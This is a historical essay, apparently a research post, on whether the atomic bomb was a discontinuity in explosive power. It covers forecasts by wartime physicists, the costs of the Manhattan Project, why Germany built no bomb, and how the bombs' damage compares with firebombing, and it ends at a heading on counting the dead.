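Measured in years of earlier progress, the Eiffel Tower was a bigger jump than the atomic bomb. It was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument, but the record had risen by only about nine meters between 1311 and 1884. If the comparison covers only freestanding structures that were still standing at the time, the tower's jump shrinks to 54 years. The pellets of 1957 went hundreds of times higher than anything before them, but rockets had been improving so quickly that this jump equaled only 35 years of earlier progress.

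Explosives had improved slowly even by ordinary standards. Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, estimates in IEEE Spectrum that most performance gains outside microchips run at 1.5 to 3% a year. If explosives had improved at that rate, Fat Man would have been about 260 to 520 years ahead of the trend. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a 2,500-fold improvement takes about 23 years, and Fat Man would have been about 20 years ahead of the trend.

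Still, Fat Man easily passes AI Impacts' test for a large discontinuity. Its lead would be under a hundred years only if chemical explosives had been improving by about 8% a year, which means doubling every nine years. They never came close to that rate over any long period. AI Impacts warns that its data probably contain many minor errors, but minor errors could not shrink the lead that much. It is therefore safe to say that the jump equaled at least several hundred years of earlier progress, though seven thousand years is only one of several reasonable estimates.

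The share of all progress that came from a single step is a steadier measure because it doesn't involve dividing by a number close to zero, though it also depends on where the trend starts and ends. Between 800 and 1945, the record for explosive power per kilogram rose from 0.55 to 4,500 times that of TNT. Measured in doublings, Fat Man accounts for 87% of that rise. Across the 38 trends in the investigation, large and robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 16% of progress measured this way.

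### The largest single weapon

A general in 1945 might have cared less about energy per kilogram than about how much damage one bomb could do. The energy of the largest single weapon is a simple proxy for that damage. Fat Man released about 3,100 times as much energy as the Grand Slam, a somewhat larger ratio than the one between Fat Man and hexanitrobenzene in energy per kilogram. But the jump in energy per bomb equals far fewer years of earlier progress than the jump in energy per kilogram, because conventional bombs had been growing quickly.

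In February 1918 a German aircraft dropped a bomb of about 1,000 kilograms on London. The Grand Slam, which the British first used in March 1945, weighed about ten times as much. If the energy of the largest bomb rose in proportion to its weight, it grew by about 9% a year between those dates. At that rate, the jump to Fat Man equalled about 95 years of progress, just short of a large discontinuity.

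Growth was faster still during the Second World War. Britain began dropping "blockbusters" of about 1,800 kilograms in the spring of 1941, and the Grand Slam, introduced four years later, was five and a half times as heavy. Extending that trend puts Fat Man only about 18 years ahead. But the wartime rate could not have lasted long, because conventional bombs could grow only as fast as the aircraft that carried them. At that rate, a bomb would have weighed about 700 tons by 1955.

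These figures are rough because they are based on two or three bombs. They also leave out explosives that armies buried instead of dropping. The Lochnagar mine of 1916 was several times as powerful as the Grand Slam, so a record that included mines would show no growth between the two, and the method would have no growth rate to divide by.

After 1945, the yield of the largest weapon grew faster than Moore's law. Wellerstein gives an estimated yield of 15 megatons for Castle Bravo, an American test of 1954, which is 750 times Fat Man's yield. The Tsar Bomba of 1961 had 2,500 times Fat Man's yield, so the record doubled about every 17 months from 1945 to 1961. It has not risen since, although designers had considered much larger bombs. A commenter on Wellerstein's 2013 article cites a Soviet memo of February 1956 that gave the weight of a 150-megaton bomb as 100 tons and also discussed a 1,000-megaton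 bomb.

### Whether fusion was a second discontinuity

AI Impacts measured the jump only for Fat Man, not for the hydrogen bomb. Its method gives very different answers for the hydrogen bomb depending on which earlier weapons the trend includes.

The EC-17 is a good test case because it was among the first hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry. It entered the stockpile in April 1954 and had 4.7 times the energy per kilogram of the Mk-18, the best fission bomb. The United States had tested the Mk-18's design about seventeen months earlier.

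| Earlier trend | Growth per year | EC-17's lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical explosives, 800–1942 | 0.1% | 1,500 |
| All explosives, 800–1952 | 1.1% | 140 |
| Fission bombs, 1945–1952 | 60% | 2 |

Whether fusion counts as a second discontinuity depends on which earlier explosives are included in the trend. Compared with the trend for chemical explosives alone, fusion looks like a huge jump, but so does almost any improvement to a fission bomb, because even a 12% gain equals more than a century of progress at the chemical rate. Including fission bombs in a trend that begins in the year 800 raises the average growth rate about tenfold, and fusion is still just above the threshold for a large discontinuity. Fusion is in line with the trend for fission bombs alone.

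The last comparison is the most sensible, because by 1952 nobody who knew about the fission programme would have used black powder to predict the next hydrogen bomb.

Under the AI Impacts method, one discontinuity is not enough to assume that progress has become faster, but two in a row start a new trend. The Mk-4 and Mk-5 both improved on Fat Man by far more than expected from the old rate, so the faster trend was in place before the first hydrogen bomb.

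This rule makes the result depend on how many weapons a researcher includes. If no fission bombs were listed after Fat Man, there would be only one discontinuity before the EC-17, and the EC-17's lead would be about 620 years, measured against the average growth from black powder to Fat Man. Adding the improved fission bombs reduces this to about two years, although the EC-17 itself is unchanged.

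Fusion stands out more when measured by the yield of the largest single weapon. Ivy Mike released about 21 times as much energy as the Mk-18. The largest fission yield had been growing by about 56% a year since Fat Man, so Mike was roughly seven years ahead of the trend. That is a little short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. At the 9% annual growth of conventional bombs between 1918 and 1945, Mike would have been 36 years ahead.

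## What scientists predicted before the first test

The atomic bomb's power per kilogram was far above the trend in explosives, but it did not greatly surprise the physicists who worked on the bomb. More than five years before the first test, two of them calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They based this on nuclear physics, not the history of explosives, and nobody could have made the calculation before the discovery of fission.

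### Before fission

Physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms held long before they knew how to release it all at once. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the public discussion back to the first years of the century. In about 1915 the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that a pound of matter might hold as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite, or some 300,000 times its own weight. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons put the energy in radium at 2.5 million times that of the same weight of TNT. These figures were reasonable, since radium's first decay alone releases about 500,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, and its products go on decaying.

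In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, called talk of using atomic energy "moonshine", but he limited this judgment to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a New Zealand newspaper report, left out the qualification and reported him as saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

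Rutherford was right that the methods he knew could not produce more energy than they used. When physicists fired protons at lithium, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, releasing about 17 million electronvolts. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released.

His remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany for London. Szilard realized that a chain reaction might be possible if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he had no evidence that such an element existed, and the beryllium reactions he proposed would not have worked. In the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann had just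 found the effect he needed, and a month later he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his request.

*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Grace's study of how well Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons. It credits him with predicting a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. That was accurate, as Fat Man released about 3,100 times as much energy as the conventional Grand Slam bomb. But in 1934 he knew what kind of reaction to look for, not whether it existed, so his patent was not a forecast that a bomb was possible.

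### Doubts in 1939

By April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that each fission released between two and four neutrons on average. This made a chain reaction plausible, but many physicists doubted it could lead to a usable bomb. When Szilard first raised the danger with Enrico Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant the possibility was remote, about 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of a book on the dangers of AI.

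Niels Bohr thought a bomb would need uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would take the efforts of a whole country. In May 1939, Francis Perrin in Paris published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass of uranium, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) includes Perrin's estimate in a review of the early forecasts. Szilard expected a bomb to be too heavy for an aircraft, and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August described one arriving in a port by boat. When war began in September, Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, believed that nobody could make a bomb.

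Physicists had good reasons to doubt that natural uranium would make a powerful bomb. Its uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to spread. Slowing the neutrons down helps, but it also slows the reaction. The number of neutrons would then take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow about threefold, and by that time the hot uranium would be flying apart. Frisch and Peierls (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*) calculated that a bomb using slow neutrons would release only about as much energy as ordinary high explosives.

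### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, and Rudolf Peierls were refugees working in Birmingham. They considered nearly pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons could sustain the reaction without being slowed. They calculated that the number of neutrons would triple in about four billionths of a second, some 25,000 times faster than with slow neutrons. A large share of the energy would therefore be released before the uranium had time to expand.

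In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 52 kilograms, nearly 90 times as much. Nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed that almost every collision would split a nucleus. This made their critical radius about four times too small, and mass grows with the cube of the radius.

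Frisch and Peierls estimated a bomb's yield much more accurately than the amount of uranium it would need. They calculated that a 4.7-kilogram uranium sphere would release about a tenth of its fission energy, equal to 9.6 kilotons of TNT, and described a 5-kilogram bomb as equal to several thousand tons of dynamite. Little Boy yielded 15 kilotons, but from 64 kilograms of uranium, so they had overestimated the energy per kilogram about ninefold. The two errors largely cancelled out because a real bomb needed far more uranium than they thought but used it far less efficiently.

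A shorter paper for non-specialists gave the yield as only 1,000 tons of dynamite. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls this figure very conservative. Even 1,000 tons was about 150 times the force of the Grand Slam, a conventional bomb that did not yet exist.

### The British and American reports of 1941

The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, whose members wrote that they began with "more skepticism than belief". In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb with 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, which was about a year and a half too early. Ord estimates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times what the committee had expected.

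American officials asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, to examine the question again, partly to check the British results. In its report of 6 November 1941, the committee estimated that a kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much energy as about 300 tons of TNT but would be only as destructive as about 30 tons (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

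The predicted explosive power per kilogram depended mainly on how much of the uranium would split. The committee expected about 2%. Complete fission of a kilogram would release 1.7 × 10¹⁰ kilocalories, and the committee took the energy of a ton of TNT as 1.2 × 10⁶ kilocalories. A kilogram of uranium would therefore match 0.02 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ (1.2 × 10⁶), or about 280 tons of TNT.

Little Boy released about 230 tons per kilogram of uranium, so the forecast was only about 30% too high, partly by luck. Three of the calculations the committee considered gave efficiencies of roughly 1 to 3.5%, but Robert Oppenheimer's was about ten times higher. Fat Man was far more efficient than Little Boy, releasing about 3,200 tons per kilogram of plutonium.

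The second figure was lower because the committee thought most of the energy would be wasted as heat. A shock wave heats the air it passes through, and a stronger wave loses a larger share of its energy this way. The wave close to a uranium bomb would be thousands of times stronger than the wave close to a pile of TNT with the same energy. The chemist George Kistiakowsky guessed that the bomb might therefore do only a tenth as much damage as that much TNT.

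Another calculation, based on the assumption that damage depends on the outward momentum of the exploding material, gave a much lower estimate. For the same energy, a light object has less momentum than a heavy one, so a few kilograms of uranium would push the air much less than thousands of tons of TNT. On this basis, 20 kilograms of uranium would match only about 30 tons of TNT. The committee thought Kistiakowsky's factor of ten much more likely, but wanted more work on the theory.

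The British were less cautious. Ord gives the energy of the MAUD bomb as about 3,600 tons of TNT, which suggests the committee expected it to do about half the damage of that much TNT. The Americans had heard that the British physicist G. I. Taylor made no such reduction, but they had not seen his calculation and had no data on explosions of this size.

About half of a fission bomb's energy goes into blast, so Little Boy's blast was equivalent to about 120 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium. The British MAUD committee's figure, which works out at 160 tons, was closer than the American committee's 30. The two committees nearly agreed on the energy released and differed mainly on how much of it would do damage.

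The Academy committee was more accurate about timing. It expected the United States to have a significant number of bombs within three or four years if it made every possible effort. The country used two in war three years and nine months after that prediction.

### Guesses at Los Alamos

Forecasts improved unevenly as the test approached. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, puts the expected yield of the plutonium bomb at 1,000 tons of TNT in autumn 1944 and about 5,000 the following spring. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, gives the most probable yield as only 4,000 tons on 10 July 1945, six days before Trinity. The organizers planned their measurements for 100 to 10,000 tons, but took safety precautions for up to 20,000.

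Scientists also bet on the result. Oppenheimer chose 200 or 300 tons, depending on the account. Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work and had no confidence in the physicists' calculations, chose about 1,000, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, chose 8,000, and Edward Teller chose 45,000. I. I. Rabi won with 18,000, which he chose because he had arrived late and the low numbers were taken.

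The official yield in 1945 was 18,600 tons. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) reports that the government raised it to 21,000 in 1963 and that a 2021 analysis of glass from the test site gave 24,800, plus or minus 2,000. Rabi's bet would have won under any of these figures.

In *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* (1945), James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the programme, recalls several people saying that the explosion was much larger than expected. He had privately guessed 4,400 tons. Soon after the explosion, Oppenheimer announced a first measurement of 2,100 tons, which his colleagues doubted. He had converted the reading incorrectly, and the correct figure was 7,000 tons.

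The simpler uranium bomb was easier to predict, and General Groves had not thought it needed a full test. On 24 July, two weeks before Hiroshima, he wrote in *Plan of Operations* (Groves, 1945) that he expected a yield of more than 10,000 tons of TNT and possibly as much as 30,000.

| Forecast | Date | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls: critical mass | March 1940 | 0.6 kg | 52 kg |
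| Frisch and Peierls: yield of a uranium bomb | March 1940 | Several thousand tons of dynamite | 15,000 tons of TNT |
| MAUD Committee: damage per kilogram of uranium | July 1941 | 160 tons of TNT | About 120 tons, by blast |
| MAUD Committee: material for the first bomb | July 1941 | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 |
| National Academy of Sciences: energy per kilogram of uranium | November 1941 | 300 tons of TNT | 230 tons |
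| National Academy of Sciences: damage per kilogram of uranium | November 1941 | 30 tons of TNT | About 120 tons, by blast |
| National Academy of Sciences: bombs available | November 1941 | In 3–4 years | In 3 years and 9 months |
| Los Alamos: yield of Trinity | July 1945 | 4,000 tons of TNT | 18,600–24,800 tons |
| Groves: yield of Little Boy | July 1945 | 10,000–30,000 tons of TNT | 15,000 tons |

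### Who was surprised

An advance can break a trend without surprising people who know more than the earlier record. Fat Man came thousands of years earlier than someone who knew only the history of explosives would have expected, but roughly when a member of the Academy committee would have expected it.

Fission was the main surprise for physicists. When Frisch explained it to Bohr in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Physicists had discussed atomic energy for almost forty years, but they had only seen nuclei lose small pieces, and hardly anyone expected a heavy nucleus to break in two. The discovery gave only six and a half years' warning before Trinity, and the first good estimate of the yield came about halfway between the discovery and the MAUD report.

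The best forecasts are easy to pick out in hindsight. A government that consulted Bohr or Tizard in 1939 would have heard that a bomb was impractical, and would have had no obvious way to know they were wrong. By late 1941 the case for a practical bomb was much stronger, because British and American physicists had calculated similar efficiencies, although the Americans had seen some of the British work.

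Most people never saw the good forecasts. The idea of a uranium bomb was public in 1939, but the figures in the press were often wild. William Laurence wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide. Szilard tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and American scientists did not censor themselves effectively until mid-1940. The MAUD and Academy reports were secret, so the bomb's power shocked almost everyone outside the programme in August 1945.

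Some people who knew about the bomb project did not believe the forecasts. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told him that the bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives", according to Wikipedia's *William D. Leahy*. Leahy had specialized in gunnery and once ran the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. He later blamed his mistake on his long experience with naval explosives, in a passage reproduced by Quotewise.

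## The wartime bomb programmes and what they cost

At least five countries studied atomic bombs during the Second World War. Their scientists started from the same published physics, but only the United States, with British help, built the factories needed to make a bomb.

| Country | Start | Leaders | Size | Main route | State at the end of the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1939, under the army from 1942 | Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer | 125,310 staff at the peak, $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | Uranium-235 and plutonium | One bomb tested, two dropped |
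| Britain | 1940 | James Chadwick and Wallace Akers | Teams in universities and industry | Uranium-235 | Part of the American project since 1943 |
| Germany | 1939 | Kurt Diebner, Werner Heisenberg and Walther Gerlach | Roughly 100 scientists, about 8 million reichsmarks | Heavy-water reactor | A reactor that never sustained a chain reaction |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | Igor Kurchatov | About 100 people in the main laboratory | Plutonium | No working reactor |
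| Japan | 1941 | Yoshio Nishina (army) and Bunsaku Arakatsu (navy) | Small groups of scientists | Uranium-235 | No enriched uranium |

Germany started faster than the United States. Two pairs of scientists alerted the German government to nuclear energy in April 1939. By the end of September the army had taken over the research, recruited the physicist Werner Heisenberg and drawn up a programme. In March 1939 the American government made its first contribution, $1,500 for Fermi's experiments, according to Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020), a survey of early reactors. Between the autumn of 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it awarded research contracts worth only about $300,000.

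The two programmes then moved in opposite directions. The MAUD report persuaded the leading American science officials that a bomb was feasible, and President Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in late 1941. The army took over the following summer and in September 1942 gave the job to Groves, who had been supervising construction of the Pentagon. American spending rose from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944. These figures come from the official history, as quoted in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Germany spent perhaps $2 million or $3 million over the whole war, at the pre-war exchange rate.

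Britain had the best early forecasts but could not spare the labour for huge new factories, which would also have been within reach of German bombers. It merged its work into the American project in August 1943. When a member of parliament asked in November 1945 what the bomb had cost the country, Prime Minister Clement Attlee replied that an estimate would be very difficult (Hansard, 1945).

The Soviet programme stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima. Stalin then put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Japan's army and navy each sponsored a group of physicists, but neither group got beyond laboratory experiments. An American air raid in April 1945 destroyed the army group's apparatus for separating uranium.

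### Where the two billion dollars went

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, when a civilian agency replaced it. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the breakdown to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge, electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
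| Oak Ridge, thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge, laboratories, headquarters and utilities | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |

About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on materials and the sites that produced them. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, received 4%. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes nearly three-quarters of the total to building the system and a quarter to running it. Construction accounted for 89% of the cost of the gaseous diffusion plant, the most expensive single facility.

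The workforce was divided just as unevenly. Los Alamos never employed more than a couple of thousand people, while the whole project had 125,310 on its payroll in June 1944. Turnover was high, with Hanford's construction force losing about a fifth of its workers every month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that the project employed about half a million people in total by the end of the war.

In its peak year the Manhattan Project took about 1% of US federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. A note in that report dates the peak to 1946, but the monthly accounts put it in 1944, when the project cost $939 million, about 0.4% of a GDP of roughly $224 billion. It used about 0.9% of the electricity generated nationally, far less than the one-seventh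 that popular accounts sometimes give. Niels Bohr, who had said in 1939 that a bomb would take the efforts of a whole country, was therefore exaggerating when he saw Los Alamos and reportedly told Edward Teller that the Americans had done it by "turning the whole country into a factory".

The bomb project accounted for about 0.7% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. By Brookings' figures, it cost a little under a third as much as the country's tanks and nearly two-thirds as much as all its conventional bombs, mines and grenades.

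### Paying for speed

Much of the cost came from pursuing several methods at once. The British MAUD report had recommended only gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through a porous barrier and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. It dismissed plutonium, electromagnetic separation and thermal diffusion, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The Americans built plants for all four methods. They also paid for heavy water in case graphite did not work in the Hanford reactors, but hardly used it.

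Pursuing methods that the British had rejected proved a useful precaution, because both bombs depended on them. Fat Man used plutonium, and Little Boy's uranium went through the electromagnetic plant.

Groves's managers also overlapped stages that a peacetime project would have done one after another. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, work on the giant plutonium complex at Hanford began only about six months after the start of the pilot plant at Oak Ridge. That left them little time to learn from the pilot plant before committing hundreds of millions of dollars.

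The early planners predicted the schedule much better than the cost. In December 1941 Arthur Compton set a target of a chain reaction by October 1942 and usable amounts of plutonium by the end of 1944. Fermi's reactor was two months late, and plutonium arrived roughly on time. But Compton's National Academy of Sciences committee had just estimated that a uranium separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, and everything else about $30 million. The three separation plants alone cost about $1 billion. Roosevelt approved the work on a total estimate some 15 to 24 times too low.

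### Why Germany did not build a bomb

American troops captured Heisenberg's last reactor in April 1945, in a wine cellar in the village of Haigerloch. Historians and participants have blamed the German failure on low priority, a lack of resources, bad physics and the scientists' own reluctance.

The dates are consistent with Germany giving the bomb low priority. Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, argues that Germany saw little need for powerful new weapons while it was winning quickly. When the advance stalled near Moscow in the winter of 1941–42, the army reviewed its research and found that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. Erich Schumann, the army's science adviser, had written to the institutes on 5 December 1941 that uranium research was justified only if it was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. The army soon cut its funding for the research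 and gave up control of it. In June 1942 the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but unrealistic in the time available. Heisenberg asked for modest funding and got it, according to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*.

This forecast was sound, since even the Americans did not test their first bomb until two months after Germany surrendered. American scientists had also expected to need several years, but the two governments drew opposite conclusions, partly because the United States could prepare for a long war.

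Germany was short of almost everything a bomb project required. Rival groups under Heisenberg and Diebner competed for scarce uranium and heavy water, and Allied bombing forced both groups to move. Wellerstein argues that Germany's failure to reach industrial production matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

The argument that bad physics held back the German programme rests largely on graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the practical choices were graphite and heavy water. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how strongly German graphite absorbed neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable. This left Germany dependent on heavy water, which was very scarce. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe's measurement, and many histories, including Reed's survey,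 have repeated the charge.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. Bothe's figure for pure carbon was more than twice the true value, partly because he did not recognize that his samples contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. But his conclusion about the graphite itself was correct. According to modern data, the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the graphite the Americans developed for Fermi's reactor. American scientists made some of the same mistakes. Fermi burned a graphite sample within two weeks of Bothe, and he too found far less boron in the ash than he should have.

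Park and colleagues credit the American success to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces. The American project also had the highest priority rating in the war economy, and within a week the War Production Board had taken over the capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and lacked enough coke even for its steel mills, which suggests that its trouble with graphite was due more to scarcity than to incompetence.

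The case that the Germans misjudged the bomb itself is stronger. Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought they overestimated its size because they never carefully calculated the critical mass for a fast chain reaction. Mark Walker contends that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics in mid-1942 either. Reed (2025), in his review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, disagrees, and the documents seem to support him. By the end of 1941, British and American reports had covered critical mass, yield and the danger of a chain reaction starting too early, and the Germans had nothing equivalent. But Reed thinks the argument is largely pointless, since Germany could not have built a bomb anyway.

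The idea that German scientists held back on purpose arose mainly after the war. Robert Jungk's 1956 bestseller presented Heisenberg as secretly trying to keep the bomb from Hitler. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, rejects this, although he worked under Heisenberg for many years and defends him on most other points. He writes that Heisenberg was relieved that the cost of a bomb spared him a moral decision, but that neither scruples nor sabotage stopped the project. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler. The Danish edition of Jungk's book printed the friendly parts of that letter but left out this statement.

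Scarce resources and low priority are enough to explain why Germany had no bomb by 1945. Poor understanding of the critical mass probably made it easier to give the bomb low priority, because a bomb that seemed to need more uranium also seemed to need more time and money. The German physicists' relief at this is hard to tell apart from a lack of enthusiasm. A keener group might have pressed Speer for more, but it would still have needed factories on the American scale.

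### The next four countries

Four more countries tested atomic bombs in the next two decades:

| Country | Decision to build | First test | Years taken | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1942 | July 1945 | 3.5 | 19–25 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 22 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.8 | 25 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | about 70 |
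| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 22 |

The starting dates are approximate, since governments often did preparatory work before committing themselves. The American date is that of Roosevelt's tentative approval.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union most. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of Fat Man, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946, also drew on a stolen American design, according to Reed. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. But spying could not supply the uranium or the factories. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American project had hired by the end of 1946.

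Britain had sent some of its best physicists to Los Alamos, but the United States largely ended nuclear cooperation in 1946. British scientists then had to reconstruct much of the work at home, partly from memory.

The American lead in finished weapons was small at first. The United States had only 2 bombs in its stockpile at the end of 1945, 9 a year later and 13 at the end of 1947. The workforce had started to shrink as soon as the war ended, while Congress argued about who should control atomic energy. Production then recovered, and the stockpile reached 50 bombs in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950.

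### Grace's puzzle

Explosives had improved very slowly. Then the United States spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the bomb, in the middle of the largest war in history, and explosive power suddenly jumped. Grace finds this timing surprising, because if physics guaranteed a huge jump, the money should not have mattered much. On her account, the spending did not cause the size of the jump.

One of her explanations is that nuclear weapons have a high minimum scale, which was the point of her toothpaste comparison. The project's accounts allow a rough estimate of that minimum. Hanford, the Oak Ridge pilot plant and laboratory, special materials, Los Alamos, other research and overhead cost about $700 million together, so a programme that had gone straight for plutonium might have cost a little over a third of what the United States spent. That is still more than five times the highest estimate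 Roosevelt saw in 1941, but the high minimum explains well under half of the spending.

The figure also relies on hindsight. In 1942 nobody had made more than a speck of plutonium. A cautious planner with plenty of time would have tested each method before choosing one, but the Manhattan Project was short of time and paid for all of them.

Grace's second explanation is that the war made speed valuable. The bomb was so powerful that at its peacetime price it would have been cheaper per unit of energy than conventional explosives, and the government could keep paying to get it sooner until that advantage was gone. This would explain why the first bombs cost roughly as much per unit of energy as conventional explosives. It also fits the parallel plants and the rush to build Hanford. She notes that uranium enrichment by several methods took around half of the budget, and that later programmes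 in other countries were much cheaper. The Soviet programme seems to be an exception, at least in labour, but Stalin also wanted the bomb quickly.

Grace points out that a country at war may be willing to buy the best weapon available even when cheaper versions exist, so heavy spending does not prove that cheap versions were impossible. The construction accounts are better evidence of whether a cheap bomb was possible, because they show how much a country had to build before it had any bomb.

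Neither explanation accounts for the timing. Germany invaded Poland only about nine months after the discovery of fission. Grace considers whether the bomb itself might explain the link, by preventing larger wars later. She is not convinced, because the world wars were already much larger than the conflicts shortly before them. She concludes that there was probably one real coincidence.

The discovery of fission seems to have been accidental, since it came out of ordinary research in physics and chemistry, but the bomb programmes that followed were less so. The Nazi regime, which started the war, had also driven Szilard, Frisch, Peierls and Teller out of the countries where they worked, and their fear of a German bomb did much to get the British and American programmes started.

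With slower funding, the jump would almost certainly have come later. The United States had spent very little by the end of 1941, and without the war it might have continued at that pace for years. Britain, with experienced scientists and the knowledge that a bomb worked, still needed almost six years in peacetime. But a ten-year delay, to 1955, would hardly have changed the measured discontinuity, reducing it from 7,500 years to about 7,490.

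It is less clear whether a slower programme would have produced a smaller jump. All four later countries took longer than the United States and none started with a weak bomb, but the Soviet Union had a proven design to copy. A peacetime inventor might well have begun with the kind of heavy test device that Korzekwa describes, but even that would probably have been a large jump.

More time could have made the first bombs better. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested using Little Boy's uranium in several bombs of the more efficient Fat Man type. Groves refused, Wellerstein writes, because he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible.

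## Damage to cities: the atomic bombs and firebombing compared

The firebombing of Tokyo destroyed a larger area than either atomic bomb. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American B-29 bombers burned nearly 16 square miles of the city, more than three times the area that Little Boy destroyed in Hiroshima five months later. The two raids killed roughly similar numbers of people, but the Tokyo raid took 279 bombers, while a single aircraft carried the Hiroshima bomb.

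| City | Aircraft | Bombs (tons) | Square miles destroyed | Deaths | Deaths per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 1 | One atomic bomb | 4.7 | 70,000–140,000 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Nagasaki, 9 August 1945 | 1 | One atomic bomb | 1.8 | 35,000–70,000 | 19,000–39,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 279 | 1,667 | 15.8 | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 5,100 to over 6,300 |
| Hamburg, July–August 1943 | About 3,100 flights | Over 7,000 | 12.5 | 35,000–60,000 | 2,800–4,800 |
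| Dresden, 13–15 February 1945 | About 1,300 | About 3,900 | 2.5 | 22,700–25,000 | 9,100–10,000 |

Most of the Japanese figures come from *How the Atomic Bomb Works*, a chapter of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's postwar report on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The tonnage and burned area for Hamburg cover four British night raids and come from the National Security Resources Board's *Fire Effects of Bombing Attacks* (1950), a guide for American civil defense.

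### Counting the dead

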